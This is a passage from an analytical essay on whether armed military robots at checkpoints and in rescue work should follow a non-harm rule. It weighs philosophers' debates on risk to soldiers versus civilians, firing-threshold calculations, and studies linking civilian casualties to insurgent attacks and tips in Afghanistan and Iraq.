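Waiting for the first shot protects people the robot might misjudge, but it is less safe for the patient. If he is lying on the robot, that shot may kill him, and the robot can shield him only if its designers have given it armour that covers him.

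Misjudgement is a serious danger because the medic's permission to use force is narrow. Enemy soldiers may lawfully capture a medic and his patient, or stop them to check that they are doing medical work, and the medic may not shoot to prevent either. A robot would have to distinguish a soldier who is running up to seize the stretcher from one who means to kill the man on it. Smoke or poor video could hide what the soldier is doing with his weapon, and battlefield noise or the strain in his voice could make speech recognition fail. Retter replies that robots may one day sense better than humans, and that they need only make fewer mistakes than people do. Waiting until someone fires removes much of the guesswork, but not all of it, because a gunman who hits the robot may have been aiming at troops nearby, whom he may lawfully attack.

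A mistake could also harm later patients. If a medical robot fires on soldiers who only want to inspect it, it has committed an act harmful to the enemy and can lose its legal protection. Retter accepts that the robot would then be worse off than if it had never carried a gun.

The Convention also forbids discrimination between friendly and enemy wounded, so if the patient is a captured enemy and the robot's own soldiers try to kill him, the robot ought to defend him. Retter thinks armies may be unwilling to build such a robot, but she does not think this is a good objection in principle, because human medics have the same duty. An army could program the robot never to fire on its own side, but the robot would then protect its patients unequally. A non-harm rule treats patients equally, but it leaves all of them without armed defence.

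Retter also wants somebody to accept responsibility before the robot goes into service. Developers might be held responsible for leaving out a legal limit, and commanders for using the robot where they could have foreseen harm. If nobody will accept responsibility, the army should not use the robot.

Retter favours arming rescue robots in principle, but concludes that armies should rely on human medics or unarmed robots until the technology works. For now, her advice has the same effect as a non-harm rule, but she would drop the restriction once robots were reliable enough. Someone who supports the rule on moral grounds would keep it even then.

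The rule restricts a robot less when the attacker is a machine. The pilot of a small attack drone is usually far away. Shooting down the drone injures nobody as long as the bullets and wreckage land clear of people, so a non-harm rule permits it.

### Whose life counts for more

Unlike the gunman on the ridge, who has already fired, the man in the coat at the checkpoint may be about to fire or may be carrying a length of pipe. The soldiers risk their own lives if they wait and a harmless man's life if they shoot. How they should divide the risk depends partly on whether a soldier's life counts for more than a foreign civilian's, a question philosophers debated at length after Israel's 2008–2009 war in Gaza.

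In *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, Kasher and Yadlin (2016) defend a doctrine, first published in 2005, for soldiers fighting terrorists who live among civilians. Kasher is a philosopher who advised the Israeli army's College of National Defense, and Yadlin is a general who became head of military intelligence. Under their doctrine, a state should try to keep its own civilians from harm first, then uninvolved foreigners in territory it effectively controls, then its own soldiers, then uninvolved foreigners in territory it does not control.

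Kasher and Yadlin justify the ranking by arguing that a soldier is "a citizen in uniform", and in Israel often a conscript, so a state that sends him into danger owes him a good reason. Defending his fellow citizens is such a reason, but they do not think the state can justify exposing him to additional danger to spare the terrorists' neighbours in a place it does not govern. They put the main responsibility for those neighbours' deaths on the terrorists who hide among them. They also deny that soldiers are always safer than civilians, because the enemy targets soldiers, who also face mines and tunnels, while civilians can often leave or take cover.

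Walzer and another philosopher, Avishai Margalit, argued against the doctrine in 2009 using four imagined cases, which Luban (2011) retells in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*. In each, Hezbollah fighters have captured an Israeli kibbutz and the Israeli army has to retake it. The hostages are Israelis in the first case, American supporters of Israel in the second, and Americans protesting against Israeli policy in the third. In the fourth, the residents have escaped and Hezbollah has brought in Lebanese villagers as human shields. Margalit and Walzer argue that the soldiers must accept the same risks for the hostages in all four cases, because none of the hostages is fighting.

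In The New York Review of Books, Kasher and Yadlin replied that the kibbutz is in Israel, so the state is responsible for everyone there. Margalit and Walzer answered that an army with effective control of a place would not need to fight its way in. They argued that if soldiers have to take risks for the hostages in the kibbutz, they have to take them on other battlefields too.

They also disagreed about warnings. Kasher and Yadlin cited more than 150,000 telephone calls Israel had made to people in Gaza, along with leaflets and non-lethal warning fire. They held that an army can make sacrifices to spare civilians without endangering its soldiers. Margalit and Walzer replied that some people stay after a warning because they are old or sick, fear looters or have nowhere to go. An army therefore has to find out whether civilians have left, which will probably put soldiers at risk.

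Luban's main contribution is to separate two duties to protect. An army has a special duty to protect its own citizens from the enemy's violence. But soldiers have a duty to protect all bystanders from the violence they themselves cause, just as a driver has to be as careful with pedestrians abroad as at home. Luban allows soldiers to reserve heroic risks for their own people, and objects only to a lower minimum of care for foreigners.

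In *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, McMahan (2010) rejects the doctrine for a different reason. He imagines that his mother sends him on a dangerous errand and, because she has a duty to protect him, tells him to keep himself safe even if this harms bystanders. He argues that her instructions cannot give him a right to harm them, and that a state's duty to its soldiers likewise cannot give them a right to impose more harm on foreign civilians than they could otherwise justify. McMahan also points out that if a soldier's life is as precious as anyone else's, it does not take priority over a civilian's.

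Kasher and Yadlin have a better argument against Walzer's advice that soldiers should accept "some risk". If every commander decides what "some" means, soldiers in neighbouring units will face different dangers for no good reason, and Kasher and Yadlin think a soldier deserves a clear answer. Walzer (2016), in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, concedes that his phrase is imprecise but says that their position has the same problem. Kasher and Yadlin accept the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians. Sometimes this rule will forbid the attack that is safest for the soldiers and leave only more dangerous ones, so they too accept some additional risk.

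The law does not settle how much risk soldiers must take to protect civilians. It requires them to take all "feasible" precautions, and Luban notes that the treaty does not define the word. But he finds no basis in the law of war for giving foreign civilians less care than one's own. An army needs its soldiers to win, but the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (2011) points out that military necessity would permit it to shift risk to civilians only if that were the best way to achieve its objective. In a counterinsurgency it often will not be, because the army needs the civilians' support.

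Luban compares the risks using a "risk transfer ratio", the extra risk a tactic puts on civilians divided by the risk it spares soldiers. He applies it to Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who had to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out, although this also gave any Germans a chance to come out shooting.

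Luban supplies some invented numbers. Without a warning, the grenade is certain to kill or injure any civilians in the cellar. If Richards shouts and there are Germans inside, he has a 50 percent chance of death or injury. Skipping the warning therefore has a ratio of 2 to 1. But if Germans are hiding in only one occupied cellar in ten, his risk from shouting is 5 percent, and the ratio rises to 20 to 1. (Luban discounts only the soldier's risk in this way. Allowing for the one cellar in ten without civilians gives 18 to 1, which makes little difference.)

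Luban argues that if all lives are equal, soldiers should not choose a tactic with a ratio above 1. He thinks their professional honour requires more, so they should sometimes accept a larger risk to spare civilians a smaller one. The absolute size of the risk matters too. A 50 percent chance of death or injury may be too much to ask of Richards, while 5 percent may be reasonable if it saves innocent people. Luban also consulted a few US Army officers with combat experience who taught ethics. One major wrote that a soldier "must not treat his own life as more valuable" than a civilian's. Luban acknowledges that the group was small and unrepresentative.

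Luban rejects the argument that a soldier's safety should come first because he is also a military asset whose survival may save others. He thinks this counts the soldier twice, as a person and for his usefulness, but counts the civilian only once, even though the civilian might be a surgeon who would have saved thousands of people. An army may also sacrifice an asset when the mission requires it, so a soldier's usefulness is a poor reason to put his safety first.

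The disagreement is smaller at a checkpoint than it was over Gaza. Kasher and Yadlin say their doctrine did not fully apply during some periods of the war in Afghanistan, where foreign troops were supposed to protect the population and the government controlled some of the contested areas. Walzer replies that the two sides were fighting over control. At a checkpoint, soldiers who decide who may pass have a good deal of control over the people in front of them, even if insurgents control the next street. Kasher and Yadlin's own ranking places uninvolved people under the state's effective control ahead of its soldiers.

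### How sure the operator has to be

These views lead to different answers about when to fire. An invented example extends the earlier calculation from a lone robot to a robot with soldiers beside it. As before, *p* is the probability that the man in the coat is about to attack. If he is and the operator holds fire, *n* soldiers die. If he is harmless and the operator fires, one civilian dies. Each soldier's life counts for *w* civilian lives.

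The expected cost of holding fire is *p × w × n*, and the expected cost of firing is 1 − *p*. Firing does less weighted harm when

*p × w × n > 1 − p*, or *p > 1 / (1 + wn)*.

| Soldiers an attack would kill | Soldier counts half as much (*w* = 0.5) | Soldier counts equally (*w* = 1) | Soldier counts three times as much (*w* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never fire | Never fire | Never fire |
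| One | Above 67% | Above 50% | Above 25% |
| Four | Above 33% | Above 20% | Above 8% |

If nobody is beside the robot, *n* is zero and the threshold is 100 percent, which no probability can exceed, so the operator never has a reason to fire.

In the simplest version of Luban's view, all lives count equally, so the weight is 1. The weight is lower if soldiers have a professional duty to accept more risk than civilians. Kasher and Yadlin's position can't be reduced to a fixed number, partly because they give a ranking and partly because they were writing about bystanders near a known terrorist, not a man who may or may not be one. A weight of 3 is just an example of a preference for soldiers.

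Armies sometimes put numbers on such choices. Walzer told Haaretz (2026) that armies tend to set rules about a justified casualty ratio. He cited media reports in which senior Israeli officers said that Israel had changed its ratio in the latest Gaza war to allow more civilian deaths, but added that it was hard for him to be specific from New York. Such ratios usually set civilian deaths against the value of an enemy target, so they differ from *w*, but choosing one involves a similar judgement.

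Now suppose the checkpoint has a camera system to detect attackers. Over several months, 10,000 people approach, and 10 of them are attackers. The alarm sounds for 90 percent of the attackers and 1 percent of everyone else, which means 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. When the alarm sounds, there is only about an 8 percent chance that the person is an attacker.

At a gate where nearly everyone is harmless, even a good detector gives mostly false alarms. An operator who knows that the system catches 90 percent of attackers might wrongly assume that 90 percent of its alarms are correct. Luban describes a similar mistake at the cellar door, where a soldier thinks about what will happen if the enemy is inside and forgets how rarely the enemy is there. For half of its alarms to be correct, the system would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09 percent, roughly a tenth of the original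 rate.

An alarm alone would not justify firing to save one soldier, whether his life counts the same as a civilian's or three times as much. But if an attack would kill four soldiers and each counts three times as much as a civilian, the formula justifies firing whenever the chance of an attack is above 7.7 percent. Since 8.3 percent of alarms are correct, the soldiers should then fire at every alarm. Over the 10,000 approaches, they would kill about 100 harmless people to save 36 of their own. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to reject either the weight given to soldiers' lives or the method.

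A better use of the alarm is to decide whom to warn. Suppose 95 percent of the harmless people who set it off stop when the operator shouts at them, while 80 percent of the attackers keep coming. About 5 harmless people and 7 attackers are left, so somebody who ignores the warning has a 59 percent chance of being an attacker. This is a large improvement, but it depends on the two tests failing for different reasons. A deaf man with a pipe under his coat could set off the alarm and not hear the warning. Shooting everyone who ignored the warning would still kill about 5 harmless people over those months.

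### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives no value to the attacker's life. If his life is worth *a* civilian lives, the threshold becomes 1 / (1 + *wn* − *a*). If he threatens one soldier, and both their lives count as much as a civilian's, the threshold is 100 percent, so the soldier could never shoot him. Most people reject this conclusion because they think a man who is trying to kill someone has made himself liable to defensive force. That is a claim about his rights, which counting lives cannot establish.

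The formula also ignores bystanders. If stray bullets would kill an average of *k* bystanders, the threshold rises to (1 + *k*) / (1 + *wn*). With one soldier at risk, equal weights and an average of 0.5 bystander deaths, the operator has to be 75 percent sure instead of 50. Civilians whom the attacker would kill lower the threshold, because they add to the deaths expected if the operator holds fire. A robot may therefore have a reason to defend the shopkeeper at the barrier even when every soldier is safe.

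A more basic objection is that a person's rights should not be weighed against the number of other people in danger. At equal weights, the threshold falls from 50 to 20 percent when the number of soldiers in danger rises from one to four, although the man in the coat has done nothing different. If he is harmless, it is hard to explain to his family that the operator needed less evidence because more soldiers were nearby. The formula also treats a civilian whom the operator kills and a soldier whom an insurgent kills as equivalent losses, but Luban's distinction between one's own violence and the enemy's suggests that they are not.

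But somebody who rejects the calculation still has to decide how much evidence is enough. A rule that soldiers may shoot only when they are certain would prevent nearly all self-defence. One alternative is a high threshold that does not fall as the number of soldiers rises, which fits the ordinary legal idea that a threat has to be apparent from what a person does. The calculation is still useful as a check, because it shows how much weight someone must be giving to soldiers' lives if he wants to fire on an 8 percent chance.

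A full non-harm rule needs no threshold of certainty, because the robot would not shoot even if it were certain. Critics can therefore point to cases that involve no doubt, such as a gunman shooting the people in the queue one after another. Giving the attacker's life full weight does not justify the rule in that case, since killing him would end one life and save several. Supporters have to argue that soldiers will usually be able to stop him, or that a machine allowed to kill in clear cases will also kill in unclear ones.

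### What changes when a robot stands in front

Margalit and Walzer discuss soldiers who come under fire from the roof of a building. They argue that the soldiers should not call in artillery, but should try to get close enough to find out who is inside or to aim directly at the men on the roof. Kasher and Yadlin would consider much of the added risk to the soldiers excessive. A robot could go in first. If the gunmen destroyed it, the army would have lost a machine to spare civilians, without endangering a soldier. Kasher and Yadlin already accept losses of that kind, so the two sides would have little left to disagree about on this point.

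The same is true at a checkpoint. If the man in the coat meets a robot well before he reaches any soldier, the operator can tell him to stop and open his coat, and can give him time to understand if he is confused or frightened. If he shoots at the robot, the operator learns that he is armed and violent, and only equipment is damaged. The soldiers no longer have to choose between firing early and risking their lives.

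Lin and colleagues list controlling potentially hostile crowds and guarding buildings among the jobs robots could take over from soldiers. They also worry that a government will go to war more readily if it risks fewer of its own troops. A writer for Lawfare argues that this is no reason to refuse technology that spares both soldiers and civilians, because refusing it would hold them hostage to put pressure on political leaders. That is a fair reply for an army already at war, but it does not show that the worry is mistaken.

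The benefit disappears if the soldiers are still within range of an attacker's weapons. Putting a robot a few metres in front of a barrier does not protect the soldiers behind the barrier from a rifle, which can kill at several hundred metres. A solid wall would protect them from the rifle but perhaps not from a large car bomb. The operator may also be in danger if he has to stay close to the robot. Before deciding that *n* is zero, a commander has to check where each soldier is and which weapons could reach him.

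Civilians are harder to keep at a safe distance than soldiers. The people waiting to pass through the gate have to come close to the robot, and an attack on it could kill them even if all the soldiers were safe. Soldiers may also have to come forward again during the day. If the robot cannot search the man in the coat, a soldier has to do it by hand, and *n* is at least 1 during the search.

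## What force and restraint cost in a counterinsurgency

A wrong shot at the checkpoint kills an innocent man. In a counterinsurgency it may also lead to soldiers' deaths later, if his brothers join the insurgents or a neighbour who knows where a bomb is buried decides not to report it. Holding fire is dangerous too, first for the soldiers at the gate. American commanders tried to balance these dangers in Iraq and Afghanistan, and researchers have since measured some of them.

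### Why protecting troops can make them less safe

The US Army and Marine Corps published a new counterinsurgency manual in December 2006, when the war in Iraq was going badly. *Paradoxes of Counterinsurgency Operations*, an excerpt from the manual, opens by claiming that an army can become less secure by protecting itself more. Troops who stay in their compounds lose touch with the people outside, look frightened and leave the initiative to the insurgents. They also lose the intelligence they need to plan operations, and their patrols are in more danger when nobody warns them about roadside bombs. The manual therefore recommends constant patrols and small bases among the population, with soldiers sharing the people's risks.

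The argument is about long-run effects, and walls still protect the people behind them from gunfire. The manual qualifies its paradoxes with "sometimes" and warns readers not to treat them as a checklist. It also says its advice to use less force doesn't apply when the enemy is "coming over the barricades".

Two of the other paradoxes apply to the checkpoint. As violence falls, soldiers have to use less force and accept more risk, because the public expects them to behave more like police. Doing nothing is also sometimes the best response, because insurgents often attack to provoke a reaction they can exploit. The manual's example of such a reaction is soldiers opening fire on a crowd.

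During the 2007 "surge" of troops, the Army set up outposts in Baghdad's neighbourhoods, and soldiers slept there. *Eating soup with a spoon*, an Armed Forces Journal article by an officer who had served in the west of the city, called these outposts a logical extension of the first paradox.

### What the 2009 directive changed

General Stanley McChrystal took command of the NATO-led coalition in Afghanistan, the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), in June 2009. A month earlier, air strikes during a battle in Farah province had killed many civilians. In his assessment of the war, part of which appeared on the blog To You From Failing Hands (2009), he wrote that ISAF's preoccupation with protecting itself had distanced it from Afghans "physically and psychologically".

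On 2 July he issued a tactical directive, an order on how troops should fight. Garamone (2009), in *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians*, described the main changes:

- Commanders had to limit air strikes on homes. If Taliban fighters took cover in a house, troops could break contact and wait for them to come out.
- Afghan forces would carry out house searches, with the support of local authorities.
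- ISAF troops could not enter or fire on a mosque, or a religious or historical site, except in self-defence.

The directive still let commanders protect troops in direct combat. It stated that restraint "entails risk to our troops", but that alienating the population would create far greater risks. Felter and Shapiro (2017), in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, trace how this approach became known as "courageous restraint". A British general proposed a medal for it, but the idea never won wide support. Felter led the team that advised ISAF units on counterinsurgency, so he is not a neutral observer.

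According to Felter and Shapiro, ISAF's records show that the number of civilians it killed or wounded fell from about four per hundred combat incidents to about two. The fall began in late May, several weeks before the directive, so the directive cannot explain all of it. Felter and Shapiro credit the new command's general emphasis on civilian casualties.

Civilians as a whole did not become safer. Insurgents harmed about 0.15 civilians per combat incident throughout the period, and total civilian deaths rose sharply in the year after the directive. Felter and Shapiro accept that limits on firepower protected the Taliban as well as civilians, and that this probably contributed to the rise. A non-harm rule for robots would not take these deaths into account, because it covers only the harm done by one's own side.

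### How many attacks follow a civilian casualty

McChrystal's argument depends on the claim that harming civilians leads to more attacks. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010) tested this claim with ISAF's records from January 2009 to March 2010. They sorted 4,077 civilian deaths and injuries and 24,937 combat incidents by district and two-week period.

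Heavy fighting produces both civilian casualties and further attacks, so the two would rise together even if neither caused the other. To separate them, Condra and colleagues used the fact that the number of civilians a fight injures depends partly on chance, such as who happens to be standing behind a wall. They grouped districts with similar recent levels of violence and a similar ethnic make-up at the same time of year, then compared what happened within each group after ISAF harmed more civilians and after it harmed fewer.

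Insurgent attacks increased after ISAF harmed civilians, but did not reliably change after insurgents harmed them. The increase was almost entirely in areas where most people were Pashtun, the ethnic group from which the Taliban mainly recruited, and it did not clearly spread to neighbouring districts. It built up slowly, peaking about 14 weeks after the casualties. Condra and colleagues think revenge best explains this pattern, with victims' relatives and neighbours joining the insurgents, who need time to absorb them. If propaganda were the cause, people in other districts should have reacted too.

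The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of the effect. According to its abstract and conclusion, an average ISAF-caused incident, with two civilian casualties, led to one more attack in an average district over the next six weeks. The introduction gives the increase as six attacks. Neither figure follows from the estimates in the appendix.

The calculation is short. The appendix estimates that each additional casualty per 1,000 residents led to 0.031 more attacks per 1,000 residents in each two-week period. Since both sides are per 1,000 residents, the size of the district cancels out, and one casualty leads to 0.031 more attacks per fortnight. Two casualties over three fortnights give

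*2 × 0.031 × 3 ≈ 0.19*.

So an average incident led to about 0.2 additional attacks over six weeks, or one for every five incidents. The paper's 95 percent confidence interval translates to about 0.06 to 0.36 additional attacks per incident. The effect is larger if the six weeks start later.

| Six-week window | More attacks per casualty, per fortnight | More attacks after an average incident |
|---|---|---|
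| Starts in the fortnight of the incident | 0.031 | 0.19 |
| Starts one fortnight later | 0.083 | 0.50 |
| Starts two fortnights later | 0.097 | 0.58 |

Adding the first and last rows gives about 0.8 more attacks in ten weeks, which is slightly too high because the two windows overlap by two weeks. The lower figures are also more believable than the paper's headline ones, because an average district of 83,000 people had about seven attacks in six weeks, and six more attacks would have nearly doubled that.

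The coalition caused fewer than 14 percent of the recorded civilian casualties, or at most about 570 people. That is equivalent to about 285 incidents of average size. If each incident led to 0.8 attacks, together they would account for about 230 of the nearly 25,000 combat incidents in the data, or less than 1 percent. The true share may be higher because some of the effect came after the ten weeks, but civilian casualties could still explain only a small part of the insurgency.

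One of the paper's own checks also gives reason for caution. Future civilian casualties cannot cause current attacks, so they should not predict them. Future coalition-caused casualties did not predict attacks in general, but in one version of the test they did predict roadside bombs (p = 0.01). This suggests that the method had not fully removed the influence of the fighting itself.

### Iraq, informers and Chechnya

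Condra and colleagues applied the same method to Iraq and found no lasting effect. If anything, attacks fell after the coalition killed civilians, although the districts in the comparison were poorly matched.

In *Who Takes the Blame?* (2010), Condra and Shapiro did find an effect in Iraq by looking at shorter periods. They tracked 104 districts weekly from February 2004 to February 2009, using records of about 169,000 attacks and Iraq Body Count's tally of civilian deaths, compiled mainly from press reports. Attacks rose after the coalition killed civilians and fell after insurgents did. Both effects lasted less than four weeks, so data in two-week blocks could easily obscure them.

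Condra and colleagues report that a typical coalition-caused incident, with two deaths, led to about 0.63 more attacks the following week in an average Sunni district. A typical insurgent-caused incident, with 3.7 deaths, led to about 0.43 fewer attacks the following week in an average district. Felter and Shapiro later gave a higher figure for coalition-caused incidents, at about two more attacks over two weeks.

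Such a quick reaction is hard to explain through recruitment, since new fighters need time to join and train. Condra and Shapiro think civilians punished whichever side had hurt them, by changing what they told the coalition. In Iraq, a single report could lead to a raid that crippled a local insurgent cell for weeks.

*The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2016) tested this explanation directly with newly declassified counts of tips from the public. The counts covered 13 of Iraq's 18 provinces from June 2007 to June 2008. They included only tips that Iraqi or coalition staff had judged useful, which excluded the harassment and death threats that made up about three in four calls to the tip lines. The median was 24 useful tips per province per week.

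Shaver and Shapiro compared weekly changes in civilian deaths with changes in tips a week later. Each civilian the coalition killed led to about 0.8 fewer tips, and each one insurgents killed led to about 0.5 more. The drop after coalition killings looks larger than the rise after insurgent killings, but in their main model the difference could be chance (p = 0.16). They had to read the numbers off printed graphs. With only 13 provinces, one unusual province could have skewed the result, but dropping any single one did not change it.

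Condra and colleagues suggest that Afghans joined the insurgents, while Iraqis stopped calling, because insurgents in the two countries needed different things. Iraq had many more coalition troops for its population and most of the fighting was in cities, so insurgents depended on their neighbours' silence. In rural Afghanistan, with fewer troops around, they mainly needed fighters. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers developed it after studying both wars and have not tested it on a third.

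Findings about particular groups are less certain. In the 2010 version of their paper, Condra and Shapiro say the effects were strongest in districts where Sunnis, Shiites and Kurds were mixed. But in *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties*, a summary of the version published in 2012, Shapiro says people in mixed areas did not turn against the coalition when it killed civilians. A commander should not use either version to decide in which neighbourhoods mistakes are acceptable.

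Chechnya provides the best-known evidence on the other side. The political scientist Jason Lyall compared villages that Russian artillery had shelled more or less at random with similar villages it had not shelled. The shelled villages later produced about 24 percent fewer insurgent attacks. Condra and Shapiro cite his study as evidence that indiscriminate violence can sometimes suppress an insurgency, perhaps because it frightens people, or kills and drives out so many that few are left to fight.

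Lyall's result refutes the claim that harming civilians always helps the insurgents. A better conclusion is that the effect depends on who harms them, whether people can punish those responsible, and how much terror the army is prepared to use. Shelling villages is still unlawful, and a democratic government that needs the villagers' consent could not use it.

These studies compared more civilian casualties with fewer, not strict rules of engagement with loose ones, and a general who tightens the rules also changes where troops patrol and which fights they avoid. The studies also counted attacks and tips, not progress toward winning. Condra and Shapiro point out that an action could increase attacks for a month and still help to end the war. Because all the studies looked at deaths and injuries, they can't show how people react when soldiers break down a door or a robot blocks the road to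 the market.

### What restraint cost the troops

The figures from Afghanistan weaken the argument that restraint protects soldiers by preventing later attacks. Halving civilian casualties from 0.04 to 0.02 per combat incident spares two civilians in every hundred incidents, which is the number harmed in an average incident where ISAF causes civilian casualties. By the estimates above, that prevents less than one attack on the coalition over the next ten weeks. If the rules that achieved this made those hundred fights even slightly more dangerous for soldiers, the soldiers could lose more than they gained. The rules would then have to be justified by the two civilians spared, the information people provide and the politics of the war.

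Many soldiers believed the fights had become more dangerous. According to RFE/RL, they complained that they couldn't call in air strikes on buildings where they suspected the Taliban were hiding, or fire on militant positions before the militants fired on them. Felter and Shapiro quote a British sergeant in Helmand province who agreed that troops had previously killed too many civilians, but said "we have got people shooting us and we are not allowed to shoot back".

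One Ranger officer described a raid in which gunfire from a two-storey compound seriously wounded one of the men. Grenades and rockets could not get through the thick walls. The platoon asked for a Hellfire missile from a helicopter overhead, but headquarters refused and told the platoon to withdraw.

The battle of Ganjgal became the best-known case. On 8 September 2009, a column of Afghan troops and American advisers walked up a valley in Kunar province to meet village elders, and insurgents ambushed it from the slopes. The advisers called repeatedly for artillery, but officers at a nearby headquarters refused most requests, and helicopters took more than an hour to arrive. Five Americans died, one of them weeks later, along with at least eight Afghans. A reporter with the column wrote that commanders had cited the new rules on civilian casualties, even though the advisers had told them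 the targets were not near the village.

Military investigators mainly blamed negligent leadership at the headquarters. The directive's defenders can say that the officers misapplied it, since it permitted fire to protect troops in contact. This defence is incomplete because an order that threatens an officer's career if he kills civilians, but barely addresses what happens if he refuses requests for help, will make some officers refuse too often. Another Ranger commander told Felter and Shapiro that his unit complied largely because it feared being responsible for shutting down its whole task force.

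General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal in July 2010, tried to correct this. He kept the emphasis on civilians, but made protecting troops an equal moral imperative and forbade subordinate commanders to add their own restrictions. But according to an excerpt of his directive published by CENTCOM, the US command responsible for the region, an officer had to determine that no civilians were present before approving a strike. An officer who could not assess the risk could not approve the strike, except under two secret conditions related to danger to ISAF and Afghan troops.

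Whether the 2009 rules increased troop losses is harder to establish than either side suggests. American deaths in Afghanistan rose from about 310 in 2009 to about 500 in 2010. But the United States also sent tens of thousands more soldiers over that period, many into areas the Taliban controlled, which would have raised losses under any rules. A fairer measure would be troop deaths per combat incident in similar places before and after the directive. Felter and Shapiro calculate this rate for civilian deaths but not for troop deaths.

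Restraint seems to have helped a group of Marines in Garmsir district, Afghanistan, in January 2010. A crowd surrounded them because of a rumour that Americans had defaced a Koran. People threw stones and bricks, and several Marines suffered concussions or other serious injuries. The rules of engagement allowed the Marines to use more force, but they did not, and the crowd went home once word spread that the Taliban had invented the story. In the following months, the battalion was among the most successful in the country at finding roadside bombs, largely because local people told the Marines where the bombs were.

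Felter and Shapiro chose this case because it supports their argument, and a battalion disciplined enough to stand still while people threw bricks at it was probably also good at talking to villagers. So the restraint may not have caused the tips. But the commanders thought their relationship with local Afghans was their best protection, and shooting into the crowd was unlikely to improve it.

### The American turn since 2025

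American policy has since moved towards the critics' position. Pete Hegseth, who became defence secretary in January 2025, had long argued that restrictive rules endangered soldiers. In February he removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, whose offices advise commanders on the law of war. In September he told generals and admirals that the United States did not fight with "stupid rules of engagement". The Pentagon took steps that year to wind down its programme for reducing civilian harm.

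The law of war has not changed, and the detailed rules for most operations are secret, so Hegseth's speech is better evidence of what he wants than of the orders soldiers receive. But an American officer who proposes that robots should accept damage without shooting back now has to persuade leaders who distrust restraint.

The critics' argument also concerns a different kind of war. War on the Rocks reports their view that habits from counterinsurgency, where policy often required more restraint than the law did, will make soldiers hesitate and lead to deaths in a large war against another army. They may be right about such a war, since a slow decision against tanks can lose a battle and the goodwill of nearby villagers matters less. But neither is a reason for a commander to loosen the rules at a checkpoint, where most of the people are civilians who will still be living there next year.

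### What carries over to robots

The complaints about courageous restraint in Afghanistan concerned people who died or might have died because somebody withheld fire. A Marine at Garmsir suffered a concussion because of such restraint, but a robot in the same position would have needed a new camera. The most serious objection to courageous restraint therefore does not apply to a rule against using force merely to save a machine.

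A non-harm rule can endanger soldiers who depend on a robot for fire support. Suppose a patrol is pinned down, as at Ganjgal, and an armed robot is the only weapon that can reach the gunmen. Under the rule the robot will not fire, and to the soldiers this is no different from an officer refusing them artillery. It might even be worse, because they can argue with an officer. An army that wants this rule should not let troops rely on such a robot for protection.

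Robots may also damage civilians' trust in a way that restrained soldiers do not. Shay argues that when the Americans send armed robots, people take it to mean that they would rather risk killing innocents with machines than risk their own soldiers. If the army will not share the danger, people may conclude that it doesn't much value their security. She adds that an army has to protect civilians' dignity as well as their lives, and that driving a robot into a home and opening fire hardly does so. Troops build trust through personal contact, which is why Petraeus told soldiers in Afghanistan to take off their sunglasses when they talked to people.

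Her argument is strongest against a robot that replaces soldiers altogether. At the checkpoint, four soldiers stand behind the robot and one of them may have to come forward to search people, so the crowd can see that they share some of the risk. A soldier behind the armoured glass of a truck also doesn't show much more trust than one behind a screen. A commander can keep part of the benefit of contact by sending the robot first and then, once the danger has passed, sending out a soldier without a helmet to talk.

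A robot that holds fire also avoids half of Shay's objection, because it doesn't put innocent people at risk to spare soldiers. The other half still applies, because people are unlikely to admire the courage of a machine that can't be hurt. The crowd at Garmsir, by contrast, saw young men bleed and hold their fire, and may have respected them for it.

Research on informers suggests that people might still provide some information with less personal contact. In Iraq, an anonymous national telephone line brought in more tips than any other channel, and other tips came by e-mail, so many informers did not need to meet a soldier. But regional and local channels together produced more tips than the national line. These included police stations and commanders' own mobile phones, and someone has to give out the commanders' numbers, which a robot is poorly suited to do.

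Hilliker expects a wrongful killing by an autonomous robot to do disproportionately more damage to public opinion than one by a soldier, because insurgents and reporters will rush to tell the story of the American robot that went rogue. He therefore advises commanders to use autonomous lethal robots when reducing their own casualties matters more than avoiding the propaganda damage from harming civilians. He thinks that may be true in an all-out war but usually won't be in a counterinsurgency. There he recommends keeping a human in charge of the trigger or arming robots with non-lethal weapons such as Tasers.

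To make his claim more precise, suppose a wrongful killing by a robot loses the army *m* times as much public support as one by a soldier. The robot does less political damage only if it makes such mistakes less than 1/*m* as often. If soldiers wrongly kill 10 people in 100,000 stops and *m* is 5, the robot has to kill fewer than 2. A robot as careful as a soldier would leave the army worse off politically. So would one twice as careful, even though it would kill five fewer innocent people.

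Hilliker gives no value for *m*. His evidence is expert opinion, the online survey by Moshkina and Arkin, and past scandals such as the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. The scandals show that misconduct by soldiers can damage a war effort, but neither involved robots. In the spoof video experiment, people judged a robot's blows more harshly than a human's, which suggests that *m* could be above 1, but the experiment involved no deaths.

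A better record of events may not reduce the damage much. Felter and Shapiro describe a 2010 raid in Ghazni province in which Rangers returned fire at a gunman and a bullet passed through him, killing or wounding a woman they could not see. The unit had images from the scene to support its account, but an Afghan presidential inquiry concluded that the Americans had killed several women and children without provocation. People might also disbelieve footage from a robot's cameras, since it would come from the army that sent the robot.

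Shay and Hilliker both reasoned mainly from doctrine, and neither measured how a population responded to ground robots, let alone to robots that held their fire. Shay discusses guns that a soldier controls remotely, while Hilliker discusses robots that fire without a human command, so someone who wants to ban all armed robots from checkpoints can't simply combine their arguments.

An army could test Shay's hypothesis with the kind of data Shaver and Shapiro used. It could introduce robots at some checkpoints before others, in random order, and compare the number of useful tips from the surrounding neighbourhoods. If tips fell where robots had arrived, even though nobody had been hurt, that would be evidence that people mind the absence of soldiers. The test would need many checkpoints, because the number of tips varies a lot from week to week.

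Even under a strict rule about shooting, robots could still harm civilians in road accidents. Of the women and children whom ISAF killed or injured in Afghanistan, Condra and colleagues attribute about 11 percent to escalation of force, typically at checkpoints or around convoys, and more than 16 percent to road accidents. A supply robot without a gun cannot cause the first kind of casualty, but it can run over a child, and the child's family may be no more forgiving because the robot was unarmed.

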